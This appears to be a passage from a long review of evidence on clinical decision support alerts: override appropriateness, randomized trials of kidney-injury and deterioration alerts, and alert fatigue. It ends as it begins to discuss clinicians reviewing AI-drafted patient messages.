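The reviewers are usually pharmacists, sometimes working with a physician or a nurse. They read the patient's chart and compare what the doctor did with criteria for that type of alert. Researchers write these criteria from guidelines and clinical experience. For a dose alert, reviewers might accept the override if the patient had tolerated the dose before or the doctor had promised to monitor them.

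Reviewers within a study nearly always agree with each other. Poly and colleagues report agreement scores of 0.79 to 0.97, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Between studies the results differ enormously:

| Type of alert | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 83–100% |
| Dose | 44–89% |
| Drug interaction | 0–84% |
| Poor kidney function | 12–88% |
| Drugs unsuitable for older patients | 14–57% |

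These are the lowest and highest results among the individual studies that Poly and colleagues list. Their abstract gives wider ranges for allergy and interaction alerts, apparently because it includes override rates from two studies that did not assess appropriateness. The high figures for allergy alerts fit the Alabama data, in which most patients had already taken the drug. But doctors' judgment about interactions is unlikely to vary from always wrong to mostly right. In two intensive care studies from overlapping months of 2016, reviewers judged 82% of interaction overrides appropriate in one and none in the other. Differences in the criteria and the choice of alerts must explain much of that gap.

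Two studies of Boston outpatients differed widely on how many overrides of interaction alerts were appropriate. For *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight and colleagues took the 62 Partners prescribers with the highest override rates and randomly selected eight interaction overrides from each. They judged 68.2% of the 496 overrides appropriate. Nanji, one of Slight's coauthors, led another study that Poly and colleagues list. It covered outpatients over the same three years and found the same override rate for interaction alerts, 60.2%, but its reviewers judged only 12% of those overrides appropriate.

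Part of the difference may lie in what counts as a good reason. Slight and colleagues at first accepted a doctor's promise to act as a good reason, then checked the charts to see whether the doctor had kept it. Of 121 promises to "monitor as recommended", only 43 led to the test within the recommended time. When doctors claimed that the patient had already tolerated the combination, the records supported this in 81% of cases. Overall, the doctor had taken the intended action in 214 of the 338 overrides judged appropriate. If only those 214 count, the share of appropriate overrides drops from 68% to 43%. That is still far above 12%, so the way each team picked its sample probably mattered too.

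Of the 158 overrides that Slight and colleagues rejected, 45 exposed the patient to a sharp fall in blood pressure, 34 to serotonin syndrome (a toxic reaction that can follow from combining certain antidepressants with other drugs), and 26 to heart damage or a disturbed heart rhythm. The hospital group had already screened these alerts for importance.

Alsaidan and colleagues judged separately whether each alert was correct under its own rule and whether the doctor was right to override it, two questions that other researchers tend to combine. A doctor may rightly override a correct alert about two interacting drugs because nothing else has worked. The Riyadh reviewers found that 80% of 307 sampled alerts were correct under their own rules and that doctors had been right to override 79% of them. The sample included roughly equal numbers of each common type of alert, although duplicates far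 outnumbered the rest in practice. Weighting each type by how often doctors overrode it raises the share of appropriate overrides to about 87%. The share was only 62% for allergy alerts, and 43% for allergies newly added to the chart, well below what other hospitals have found.

O'Sullivan and colleagues found a similar spread for interaction alerts, with inappropriate overrides making up from 3.2% to over 90% of the total, so an average would mean little. Most overrides of allergy and duplicate alerts are probably right, but there seems to be no reliable figure for interaction alerts.

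### The harm that follows overrides

Only five of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review looked at whether patients came to harm. In all five, inappropriate overrides led to more adverse drug events. One of them reviewed 2,448 alerts overridden in six intensive care units between July 2016 and April 2017. The reviewers judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate. They counted 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones.

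The number of events in each group follows from these figures:

appropriate: 1,998 overrides × 2.74% = 55 events

inappropriate: 450 overrides × 16.5% = 74 events

74 / (74 + 55) = 57%

Fewer than one in five overrides were inappropriate, but they accounted for more than half of the events. If the patients in the inappropriate group had faced the same risk as those in the appropriate group, they would have had about 12 events instead of 74, which would have cut the total nearly in half. This is the best evidence that dismissing alerts can matter a great deal even where most dismissals are right. The other 55 events followed overrides that the reviewers endorsed, so an appropriate override is not necessarily harmless.

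The sixfold difference may overstate the danger, though. A potential adverse drug event is an error that could have hurt the patient, whether or not it did, so an override that reviewers call inappropriate will often count as one automatically. Reviewers who see in the chart that a patient was harmed may also be quicker to fault the override. And the study can't show what would have happened if the doctors had followed the alerts, because they overrode the alerts in all of these cases.

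### Trials of kidney-injury alerts

Comparing patients whose doctors heeded an alert with patients whose doctors dismissed it doesn't show whether heeding alerts helps. Doctors are more likely to act on an alert when the patient already looks ill, so the heeded group may do worse even if heeding helps. A randomized trial avoids this bias by displaying alerts for a randomly chosen group of patients and hiding them for the rest, so the two groups are otherwise similar.

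Acute kidney injury, a sudden drop in the kidneys' ability to filter blood, has had more of these trials than most conditions. It causes no symptoms, and doctors record it in fewer than half of the hospital patients who have it. Software can detect it from a routine blood test for creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys normally remove. In the first randomized trial, at the University of Pennsylvania, doctors received alerts for 1,201 patients and no alerts for another 1,192. According to *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a review for children's kidney specialists, the two groups did not differ in kidney function, dialysis or death after seven days.

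*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger trial with 6,030 patients at six hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. In the alert group, anyone who could write orders saw a pop-up about the patient's kidney injury, with a list of tests. It reappeared each time they opened the chart until they agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis. In the comparison group, the software recorded alerts without showing them to anyone.

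Doctors did notice the pop-up. They ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients in the alert group and 34.8% in the comparison group, and added the diagnosis to the chart for 70% and 63%, respectively. But within 14 days, 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the comparison group had a worsening injury, needed dialysis or died.

At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of 379 patients in the alert group died (15.6%), compared with 33 of 386 in the comparison group (8.6%). Wilson and colleagues calculated that chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, and found that the death rate at those hospitals two years earlier had also been 8.6%. They examined extra fluids, the type of clinician who saw the alert and the number of other alerts, but found that none of these explained the gap. They suggested that the pop-up may have distracted clinicians from more important work, or pushed them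 to act when nothing was needed.

The alert may not have caused these deaths. To raise the death rate by seven percentage points, it would have had to change care with fatal results for at least seven in every 100 patients. Across the six hospitals, the largest measured change in treatment, in orders for fluids, was under four percentage points. The researchers also grouped the hospitals by teaching status only after seeing that their results differed, and they warned against attributing the difference to that status. At the four teaching hospitals, slightly fewer patients died with the alert than without it. Still, the trial went ahead without patients' consent because everyone involved had assumed that an alert was harmless, and the researchers concluded that this assumption was wrong.

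### When doctors follow the advice and patients do no better

One criticism of the 2021 trial was that its alert identified a problem but included no advice on what to do about it. Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023), in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, therefore tested an alert that named drugs the doctor might stop. The 5,060 patients were taking at least one of three kinds of drug: anti-inflammatory painkillers, a family of blood pressure drugs, or proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid. Within a day, doctors had stopped one of these drugs for 61.1% of patients in the alert group and 55.9% in the comparison group. Worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death occurred in 23.1% of the alert group and 25.3% of the comparison group, a difference that could be due to chance.

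The effect varied by drug. The evidence for stopping painkillers is strong, but doctors stopped them for 79% of patients without any alert, so the alert could change little. It had its largest effect on the blood pressure drugs, which doctors stopped for 71% of patients with the alert and 62% without it, yet these patients did no better. Specialists disagree about whether stopping those drugs helps. Only patients on proton pump inhibitors seemed to benefit, and the researchers attributed about a tenth of that benefit to stopping the drug.

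For an alert to improve patients' health, it has to change what doctors do, and the change has to be the right one. The expected benefit is the product of the two:

fall in bad outcomes = share of patients whose care changes × fall in risk for each of them

In the 2023 trial, the alert changed care for about 5.2% of patients, and the rate of bad outcomes in the whole group dropped by 2.2 percentage points. If stopping the drug had prevented a bad outcome in one in ten of the patients whose care changed, which would be a large effect for a drug, the rate would have dropped by only half a point. For stopping drugs alone to explain the full drop, it would have had to prevent a bad outcome in 42% of those patients, but only about 25% of patients had a bad outcome in the first place. Either the alert helped in some other way or most of the difference was due to chance.

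Yale's researchers then tested advice from a dedicated kidney team, which sent recommendations for each patient through the electronic record. The trial, *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, included 4,003 patients at seven hospitals. Doctors carried out 34% of the recommendations when they could see them, compared with 24% when the recommendations were hidden, according to MedPath's *Can a Kidney Action Team Improve Patient Outcomes?* Patients did no better when their doctors saw the advice, with 19.8% having a bad outcome, compared with 18.4% when it was hidden.

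Sending a specialist to see the patient hasn't worked either. At the University of Chicago, researchers used a machine-learning score to identify 180 patients at risk of severe kidney injury and randomly assigned half to a visit from a kidney specialist. ACDIS's *AI-triggered nephrology consult fails to prevent acute kidney injury in trial* reports that the visits did not prevent the rise in creatinine that signals an injury. The trial was small, but a visit is much harder to dismiss than a pop-up, so the main obstacle is probably the lack of a proven treatment for most kidney injuries rather than inattention. Without such a treatment, even perfect attention to the alert would do limited good.

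### Drug interactions and primary care

Evidence on drug interaction alerts, which are among the most common alerts, is thin. In *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025) searched 35 years of research and found seven randomized trials and one other controlled study, with 43,413 patients in total. The alerts roughly doubled the odds that prescribers would change their decision. They did not significantly reduce harm from interactions, but the estimate was imprecise, consistent with anything from a 44% fall in the odds of harm to a 34% rise.

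Baysari, Li and colleagues, in *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, compared five Australian hospitals before and after they introduced electronic records. Two turned on interaction alerts and three left them off. Pharmacists reviewing the charts found 37,229 potential interactions, of which 200, or 0.5%, had harmed the patient. The alerts made no significant difference to the rate of harm or the number of clinically relevant interactions.

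Only 1 in 200 potential interactions caused harm, which supports doctors' decisions to dismiss these alerts. The low rate of harm also makes any benefit from the alerts very hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harm from 0.5% to 0.4%, researchers would need about 70,000 potential interactions in each group, nearly four times as many as this study had. Even if interaction alerts prevent a fifth of the harm, no study so far would have shown it.

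In primary care, clinicians may not act on reminders at all. In a trial at 65 primary care centres in Stockholm, software flagged patients with gaps in their kidney care, such as people with diabetes who lacked a recent creatinine test. The researchers randomized whole centres so that no doctor would see alerts for some patients but not others. In the interview *CKD Alerts Did Not Improve Primary Care Screening*, Créon (2026) said the alerts improved neither screening nor later care. In a second interview, *CKD Alert Design May Limit Clinician Action*, Créon (2026) said the trial therefore can't show whether finding kidney disease earlier would have helped. Some centres had tested 27% of their patients and others 84%, so local routines appear to matter far more than the alert.

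A Chinese trial with 3,390 patients at 30 primary care centres reached a similar result. HealthDay's *Clinical Decision Support System Does Not Improve CKD Outcomes* reports that kidney specialists trained doctors at every centre, but only the decision support group also got the software. The trial looked for better outcomes over six months, which is a short time for a disease that usually develops over years.

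### Alerts that summon a team

Alerts for deteriorating patients have done better. Thomas Nahass and colleagues studied the Epic Deterioration Index, which combines vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' assessments into a risk score every 15 minutes. At 11 hospitals in New Jersey, a score above 60 sent a message straight to the phones of the rapid response team, critical care staff who go to patients in trouble. Ward doctors did not have to close a pop-up before help could come. According to HIT Consultant (2026), the software sent no message if the patient was already in intensive care, was receiving comfort care, or had set off a similar alert within six hours.

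The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients. After the hospitals introduced the system, the death rate among such patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, according to RWJBarnabas Health (2026), the hospital group that ran it. The share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, and transfers to intensive care did not significantly increase.

These figures compare patients before and after the change, so something else may have lowered the death rate. The hospitals also trained staff and added alerts within the record, and the researchers credit the combination. The raw figures imply a 24% drop in the odds of death, but the researchers put it at 18% after adjusting for differences in the patients' risk. Even an 18% drop would mean one life saved for about every four extra calls, which seems too large an effect for the calls alone to explain. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence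 (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, therefore describes the result as an association.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), an earlier study of the same index at one academic hospital, compared patients whose scores fell just above the alert threshold with those just below it. The two groups should be almost equally ill, so a sudden difference at the threshold probably comes from the alert. Patients above it were 10.4 percentage points less likely to need a rapid response call, move to intensive care or suffer a cardiac arrest. But this study counted a rapid response call as a bad outcome, whereas in New Jersey more of these calls helped save lives, so although both results support the index, neither confirms the other.

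The strongest evidence comes from a randomized trial of another early warning system, CONCERN, covering 60,893 hospital stays. CONCERN's model learns from patterns in how nurses monitor patients. Patients whose care teams received the warnings had a 35.6% lower risk of death than those under usual care, and their stays were 11.2% shorter. This effect is much larger than any kidney alert has achieved. One plausible reason is that staff can do a lot for a deteriorating patient if they arrive early. Another is that a nurse's unease is useful information about the patient that a doctor elsewhere in the hospital would not otherwise have.

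### Why before-and-after studies look better

Kidney alerts have an impressive record in studies without randomization. When *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* summed up the field in 2024, seven of ten such studies had reported better outcomes for patients, while the three randomized trials had found little benefit and some signs of harm. The authors' own randomized trial, with 2,208 patients, found no benefit either. The pattern is clear in the death rates:

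| Study of kidney-injury alerts | Design | Deaths without alert | Deaths with alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania trial | Randomized | 7.1% | 7.7% |
| Wilson and colleagues, 2021 | Randomized | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Wilson and colleagues, 2023 | Randomized | 11.2% | 10.0% |
| Study of 64,512 patients, cited by Wilson and colleagues | Before and after | 10.2% | 9.4% |
| Study of an alert with a care bundle | Before and after | 36.7% | 30.5% |

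The last row comes from *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle*, which tested an alert together with a set of recommended steps. As with the sepsis alerts, looking harder for a condition can lower its death rate without saving anybody. Suppose that 367 of 1,000 patients with a recorded kidney injury die. After the hospital introduces an alert, doctors test more patients and find 200 mild cases they would have missed before, of whom 10 die. The death rate falls from 36.7% to 31.4% (377 of 1,200), although the same people have died. In the actual study, the fall was statistically clear only in the mildest stage of injury, where extra testing would add the most cases. Other improvements in care over the same period would also make the alert seem more effective.

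The randomized trials don't rule out a modest benefit, however. In the three trials in the table combined, about 9.4% of patients died without the alert and 9.1% with it, and the true effect could be anywhere from 1.3 percentage points fewer deaths to 0.6 points more. The 0.8-point fall in the large before-and-after study is within that range, but the 6.2-point fall, which was in much sicker patients, is not. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths, but fewer patients whose injury got worse.

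### What would settle the question

Chart reviews would be more convincing if reviewers saw each chart only up to the moment of the alert, so that what happened next couldn't sway them. They should also judge the alerts that doctors accepted. A doctor who cancels a useful painkiller because of a false allergy warning has made a mistake too, and reviewers who sample only overrides won't find it.

Measuring an alert's effect on patients requires randomized trials, which must be larger the less the alert changes care. Suppose a quarter of patients would have a bad outcome without the alert, and the alert changes treatment for 5% of patients and prevents a bad outcome in one in ten of those. A trial would need about 117,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. At the pace of the 2021 Yale trial, enrolment would take about 70 years. If the alert changed treatment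 for half the patients, 1,100 in each group would be enough. It therefore makes sense to test first whether clinicians act on an alert, and to run the large trial only if they do and a good treatment exists.

Very large trials are feasible when researchers use electronic records to enrol patients and track their results. The Stockholm researchers expected their trial to cover about 780,000 people, according to Find Trial's *Improving detection and care for chronic kidney disease in Stockholm*. Existing interaction alerts could be tested this way too, by switching off one class of alert at randomly chosen hospitals. Persuading hospitals to take part may be harder than doing the statistics. Baysari told Australian Pharmacist's *Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?* that the team had "a lot of trouble" finding hospitals willing to leave interaction alerts off, because everyone assumed that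 the alerts worked.

Hospitals adopting a new system can test it more easily, since they rarely switch it on everywhere at once. They can randomize the order in which wards or hospitals get it, and compare those that have it with those still waiting. British researchers did this with a kidney injury alert, a care bundle and staff training. Across 24,059 episodes of kidney injury, patients went home sooner but were no less likely to die. The New Jersey group tried its deterioration alert at one hospital and then extended it to ten more. Randomizing the order of those ten would have given much stronger evidence about whether the alert saved lives.

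## Does volume, repetition or workload cause dismissal?

Alert fatigue is the usual explanation for why doctors dismiss so many alerts, but researchers use the term for at least two processes. Doctors may have too much to deal with, or they may have seen the same alert too often. Most of the evidence comes from records of what doctors clicked, which don't show what they were thinking.

### Overload and desensitization

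Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) compare two explanations for alert fatigue, cognitive overload and desensitization, in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. Under cognitive overload, clinicians receive more information than they have the time or attention to sort, so they miss relevant alerts among the irrelevant ones. Acceptance should then fall as clinicians get more work, more complicated patients or more useless alerts. Under desensitization, clinicians respond less to an alert each time they see it, even when they aren't busy. Acceptance of a new alert should then be highest in its first months and decline afterwards.

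The remedies also differ. A hospital can treat overload by cutting useless alerts or reducing workload, and desensitization by retiring old alerts or changing how they look. Both processes could operate at once.

Clinicians may also dismiss alerts because the alerts are wrong. A doctor who gets more alerts usually gets more false ones, and would accept a smaller share of alerts even with unlimited time. So a low acceptance rate among clinicians who receive many alerts is consistent with overload but doesn't prove it.

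### The New York study

Ancker and colleagues tested both hypotheses on the records of 112 primary care clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners) at a network of community health centers in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, the software showed them about 1.27 million reminders, such as those for vaccinations and cancer screening, and 326,000 drug interaction and allergy alerts. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, so that rate could hardly fall further.

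Acceptance of reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats, which the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. About 26% of reminders and 32% of drug alerts were repeats. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference.

Ancker and colleagues looked for desensitization by following six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one of them, a flu vaccination reminder for older patients. The researchers think this was because more patients had been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months before slowly declining, and the other three had no clear pattern. The researchers concluded that the data were consistent with overload from complex work and repeated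 alerts, but did not support desensitization.

The case for overload is weaker than the 30% figure suggests, because adding reminders lowers the acceptance rate even if clinicians do exactly what they did before. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. At an acceptance rate of 20%, that means acting on 0.64 of them. If another reminder appears and the clinician still acts on 0.64 per visit, the rate becomes

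0.64 / 4.2 = 15%

which is a drop of 24%. Most of the 30% could therefore be arithmetic.

In *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support*, a redesign caused one alert to fire 4.92 times per patient instead of 1.12 times. Clinicians clicked its link 0.67 times per patient both before and after. The click rate per alert therefore fell from about 60% to 14%, which could be mistaken for severe fatigue.

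A constant number of actions per visit could be a sign of overload, if doctors have time for only one extra task however many reminders appear. Or perhaps only one of the reminders was worth acting on.

The finding on repeated reminders is just as ambiguous. When clinicians in New York had dismissed a reminder the first time, they dismissed 88% of its later appearances for that patient, compared with 52% when they had first accepted it. They might have been tired of seeing it, but a clinician who had a good reason to dismiss it the first time probably still had that reason later.

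Two other results don't fit the overload explanation well. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, perhaps because their patients took more medicines and needed more care. Nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert, after adjustment for how ill their patients were and how many alerts were repeats. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners have less training in pharmacology and so rely more on the software. If so, clinicians' responses depend on what they know as well as on how many alerts they get.

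The finding that workload made no difference covers only yearly totals. A clinician who fits 600 visits a year into one busy day a week may be more rushed on that day than a colleague who spreads 2,000 visits evenly. The researchers had no data on time pressure or interruptions, so they couldn't tell whether clinicians dismiss more alerts when they are rushed or interrupted.

### Two studies that found a decline

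*Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (Embi and Leonard, 2012) found that physicians became less responsive over time to alerts that a patient might be suitable for a clinical trial. According to Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials*, 178 physicians received 907 alerts over 36 weeks and at first responded to about half. The response rate dropped by 2.7% every two weeks, to around 35% by the end. Referrals to the trial fell much faster, from about 33% to 9%, according to Health Data Management's *Study*.

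Yet 907 alerts among 178 physicians is only about five each, or one every seven weeks. Doctors probably wouldn't grow numb to something they saw so rarely, although some may have received many more alerts than others. Physicians may instead have referred their most suitable patients first, leaving later alerts to concern patients who had said no or whom the doctor had already ruled out. That would also explain why referrals fell faster than responses, since a doctor can answer an alert by saying that the patient is unsuitable.

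*Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses* (Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues, 2022), a much larger study from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), followed a single alert through 55,649 visits to 418 physicians. The alert appeared when a patient's questionnaire answers suggested at least mild depression. The physician could add a diagnosis, open further guidance, or record what had been done, such as starting treatment. The alert was passive, so the physician could also ignore it.

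The researchers counted all the reminders of any kind that each physician had seen in the previous 90 days, leaving out drug alerts:

| Alerts seen in the previous 90 days | Adjusted chance of responding to the depression alert |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 125 | 39% |
| 125–333 | 42% |
| 334–720 | 32% |
| More than 720 | 20% |

After adjustment for differences between patients and physicians, the odds of a response were 0.38 times as high in the top group as in the bottom group. The result held when the same physicians were compared at different times, so unresponsive doctors receiving more alerts can't fully explain it.

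Physicians responded to 50% to 60% of the depression alerts until June 2019, when the number of other alerts per visit doubled from 0.6 to 1.2. The response rate then declined gradually over many months, starting before a major software upgrade that November and the pandemic shutdown the following March. If the extra alerts had only overloaded physicians during the visit, the rate should have dropped at once. A slow decline is easier to explain if physicians were gradually learning that alerts weren't worth their attention. Other alerts in the same visit had a separate, smaller effect, lowering the chance of a response from 35% with no other alerts to 30% with three or more.

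The UCLA study can't cleanly separate alerts from workload, though. A physician's 90-day alert count rises with the number of patients as well as the number of alerts per patient, so the top group may include the busiest doctors. The researchers also didn't adjust for the date, so anything else that discouraged responses after mid-2019 would look like an effect of exposure. Finally, doctors who didn't respond to the alert may still have been treating the patient's depression. In 39% of visits, the patient had received an antidepressant prescription within the past year.

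### Why New York and Los Angeles differ

The New York clinicians may already have been responding to so few reminders that their response rate had little room to fall. The median clinician there received 4,227 reminders a year, or about 1,040 every 90 days, well above the 720 that put a UCLA physician in the top group. The New York clinicians accepted 19% of reminders, and the top group at UCLA responded to 20% of depression alerts. The two rates measure different things, so the match may be a coincidence. But if exposure to alerts in general makes doctors stop responding, the New York clinicians' earlier alerts would have led them to accept a new reminder at a low rate from the start, and that rate would have stayed low. This is roughly what Ancker and colleagues saw.

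Each extra alert within a visit was associated with a 30% drop in acceptance in New York, but extra alerts made no significant difference for the top group at UCLA. The arithmetic above probably explains much of this gap. At UCLA, Murad and colleagues tracked the response to one particular alert, so adding others didn't automatically lower the rate. This makes UCLA's smaller effect the better estimate of what competing alerts do.

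Together, the two studies suggest that months of exposure to alerts matter more than the number of alerts on the screen at any moment. This would be desensitization to alerts in general rather than to one particular message. It also fits the Singapore researchers' description of a habit of closing pop-ups.

### What a fast click shows

Some researchers look for fatigue in how long alerts stay open, because a doctor who has stopped reading them should close them quickly. At Duke University's hospitals and clinics, clinicians closed 67% of inpatient alerts and 39% of outpatient alerts in under three seconds, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*. The median clinician saw only 12 timed alerts a month, so spent less than a minute a month on them. But the 5% of clinicians with the most alerts received 41% of the total, and averaged 169 alerts and 13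 minutes a month.

Three seconds is enough to read about 12 words, so a clinician who clicks within that time can't have read a longer alert in full. They haven't necessarily ignored it, because someone who has seen the same alert 20 times can recognize it from the title and may already have decided what to do.

A slow response doesn't prove careful thought either. At Duke, how long an alert stayed open depended largely on what it required. Alerts that took one click stayed open for two to four seconds, while those that required a typed reply or a choice from a menu stayed open for six or seven. Safety alerts stayed open for 5.2 seconds, compared with 2.6 for other alerts, but they were also more likely to require typing. Typing nonsense, as some doctors did in Riyadh, also keeps an alert open longer.

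During the study, Duke introduced one new alert, which asked clinicians how they planned to respond to a patient's high blood pressure. Its median dwell time was 10 seconds for the first two months, fell to six in the third, and stayed there. Clinicians may have become desensitized, or they may have learned where the options were on the menu. Six seconds was also the usual time for outpatient alerts of this type. The researchers couldn't tell whether the faster answers led to worse care.

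### Late in the shift

Time pressure and tiredness change by the hour, so measuring their effect requires hourly data. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial published in Nature Medicine that collected such data. The trial tested SHAKED, a decision support system built on several large language models, for four weeks in a busy emergency department. Doctors chose whether to open SHAKED, and their odds of doing so fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift. At that rate, a doctor with an even chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 21% chance after four hours and a 7% chance after eight.

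Use also fell over the four weeks, from 68% to 30%. Bad advice doesn't seem to have been the reason, since expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate. Tiredness during a shift can't easily explain this longer decline, because doctors rest between shifts. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have noticed that the tool didn't speed up their work. Patients stayed 4.9 hours on average with or without it.

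This is good evidence that doctors skip optional software late in a shift, but skipping software isn't the same as dismissing an alert. The doctors were also selective. Their odds of using the tool were about three times as high for radiology consultations. Use can also rise over time, as it did among clinicians at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. In July 2024 no clinic used the AI tool in more than 54% of consultations, but by September seven clinics exceeded 60%.

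There is little evidence on whether the time of day affects how doctors respond to alerts. A British trial used pop-ups to ask doctors to enroll patients with heart failure. On the days they saw these pop-ups, the doctors also saw a median of 28 unrelated alerts. *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care* reports that dismissed pop-ups were not significantly more likely to have appeared out of hours than those that got a definite answer. This is a poor test of tiredness, because a doctor who sees an alert at 9 p.m. may have just started a night shift.

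### What doctors say about it

Time pressure is prominent in general practitioners' accounts. Gani, Litchfield and colleagues (2025) reviewed nine studies of their views, five of them from the United Kingdom, in *Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care*. One doctor described working through three or four of a patient's six or seven reminders, then leaving one about anticoagulants because "that's another 5 or 10 minutes of consultation". This doctor had read the reminder and may well have agreed with it. Closing a reminder takes three seconds, but acting on it can take up most of an appointment, and dwell times measure only the closing.

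Another doctor complained that there were so many boxes on the screen that "you don't see everything", which is close to the overload hypothesis. A third had seen many warnings so often that they could predict them, and considered these warnings educational. In a computer log, this doctor would look desensitized, despite having already learned what the alerts were meant to teach.

*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 junior doctors in Australia, who described both overload and desensitization. One doctor would read an alert properly the first time and afterwards rely on remembering that it wasn't relevant. Some became careful again after a mistake, but only for a while. Shift type and time of day also affected how fatigued they felt.

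But many of these doctors did not feel fatigued by the alerts they dismissed fastest. Some found an alert tiring when they had to work out what it meant and how to respond. A short dwell time may therefore mean that the alert doesn't bother doctors. However, doctors can't tell interviewers about alerts they failed to notice.

### Measuring alert fatigue

These studies are hard to compare because they measured different things. Ancker and colleagues counted accepted alerts, Murad and colleagues counted clicks on any option, and the Duke researchers measured time in seconds, but none checked whether each response was right for the patient.

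Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined a way to measure alert fatigue. That review used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Researchers cannot use this measure to test whether more alerts cause fatigue, because it counts the alerts themselves as fatigue. Ten of the 22 reviews reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

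Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a statistically significant and lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after controlling for other influences. Accepting a correct alert and overriding a wrong one can both be appropriate, so in the simplest case the rate is

appropriate response rate = (alerts rightly accepted + alerts rightly overridden) / all alerts

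This is a clear improvement on the override rate, but it could miss severe fatigue where most alerts are false. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 monthly alerts are correct. At first, doctors accept 60 of these and override all 900 false ones, so their rate is 96%. A year later they accept only 20 of the correct alerts, and the rate is still 92%. If they overrode everything without looking, it would be 90%. Reporting the correct alerts separately would show the change much better, because acceptance of those fell from 60% to 20%.

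The measure also depends on when the baseline was taken. Clinicians who had already stopped responding by then would show no further decline, so they would not count as fatigued. This may have happened in New York. Ray and colleagues present their measure as a hypothesis and want researchers to test whether such declines go together with more alerts, less relevant alerts, and signs of overload, distrust or desensitization.

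They also suggest comparing types of alert. If doctors override every type at about the same rate, fatigue is a likely cause. If they wrongly override one type in particular, they may be misjudging that risk, or the alert's explanation may be poor. The Alabama prescribers seem fatigued by this measure, because they overrode allergy alerts almost as often when the recorded reaction could be life-threatening as when it was less serious.

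Ancker and colleagues cite a small chart review that examined whether overrides of warfarin interaction alerts were appropriate. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that appeared at the same time. This supports the overload explanation more directly than a low acceptance rate does, because it concerns alerts that doctors should have heeded.

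### An experiment that could decide

A randomized trial could separate these causes if it varied the number of alerts and the share of repeats independently. Researchers would assign clinicians to three groups. The first would see every reminder. The second would see a quarter fewer because the software hid repeats, and the third would see a quarter fewer because it hid low-value first-time reminders. All three would still receive the same set of test alerts, and reviewers would check the chart to confirm that each test alert was correct for the patient. Halfway through, a random half of each group would start to see the test alerts in a new design.

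If overload causes dismissal, both groups with fewer reminders should soon accept more of the test alerts, especially late in a shift or on a crowded day. If repetition causes it, the group without repeats should accept more test alerts than the other reduced-reminder group, even though both see the same number of reminders. If clinicians have become desensitized to the look of the alerts, the new design should raise acceptance for a while in every group. If clinicians dismiss alerts only when the alerts are wrong, they should accept nearly all of the test alerts from the start in every group.

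The Australian experiment with university students came closest to this, but the students had no patients waiting and hadn't spent years closing pop-ups.

A trial in real clinics would need many clinicians because their response rates already vary widely. At UCLA, the middle half of physicians responded to between 7% and 72% of depression alerts. Recording each clinician's responses for a few months before the trial would make it possible to adjust for these differences, and would provide the baseline needed for Ray and colleagues' measure.

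## Do clinicians catch the errors of an AI whose work they must approve?

When an AI writes a reply, a visit note or a scan reading, no alert marks the errors, so the clinician has to find them. AHRQ describes clinicians in this position as the "final filter". In experiments with planted errors, clinicians have often missed half or more of them. But in actual use they discard most AI-drafted messages, and in some studies they have done better work with a flawed AI than without one.

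### From a parent's message to the send button

Suppose a mother writes through a patient portal that her son has been vomiting since yesterday, has a stomach ache and can't stop drinking. The hospital's software passes her message to a language model, along with information such as the boy's last visit note and earlier messages in the thread. The model drafts a reply that says this sounds like a stomach virus, recommends rest and small sips of fluid, and asks her to call if he is no better in two days. The draft appears beside her message in the doctor's inbox. The doctor can send it as it stands, edit it or write a new reply, and nothing reaches the mother until the doctor presses send.

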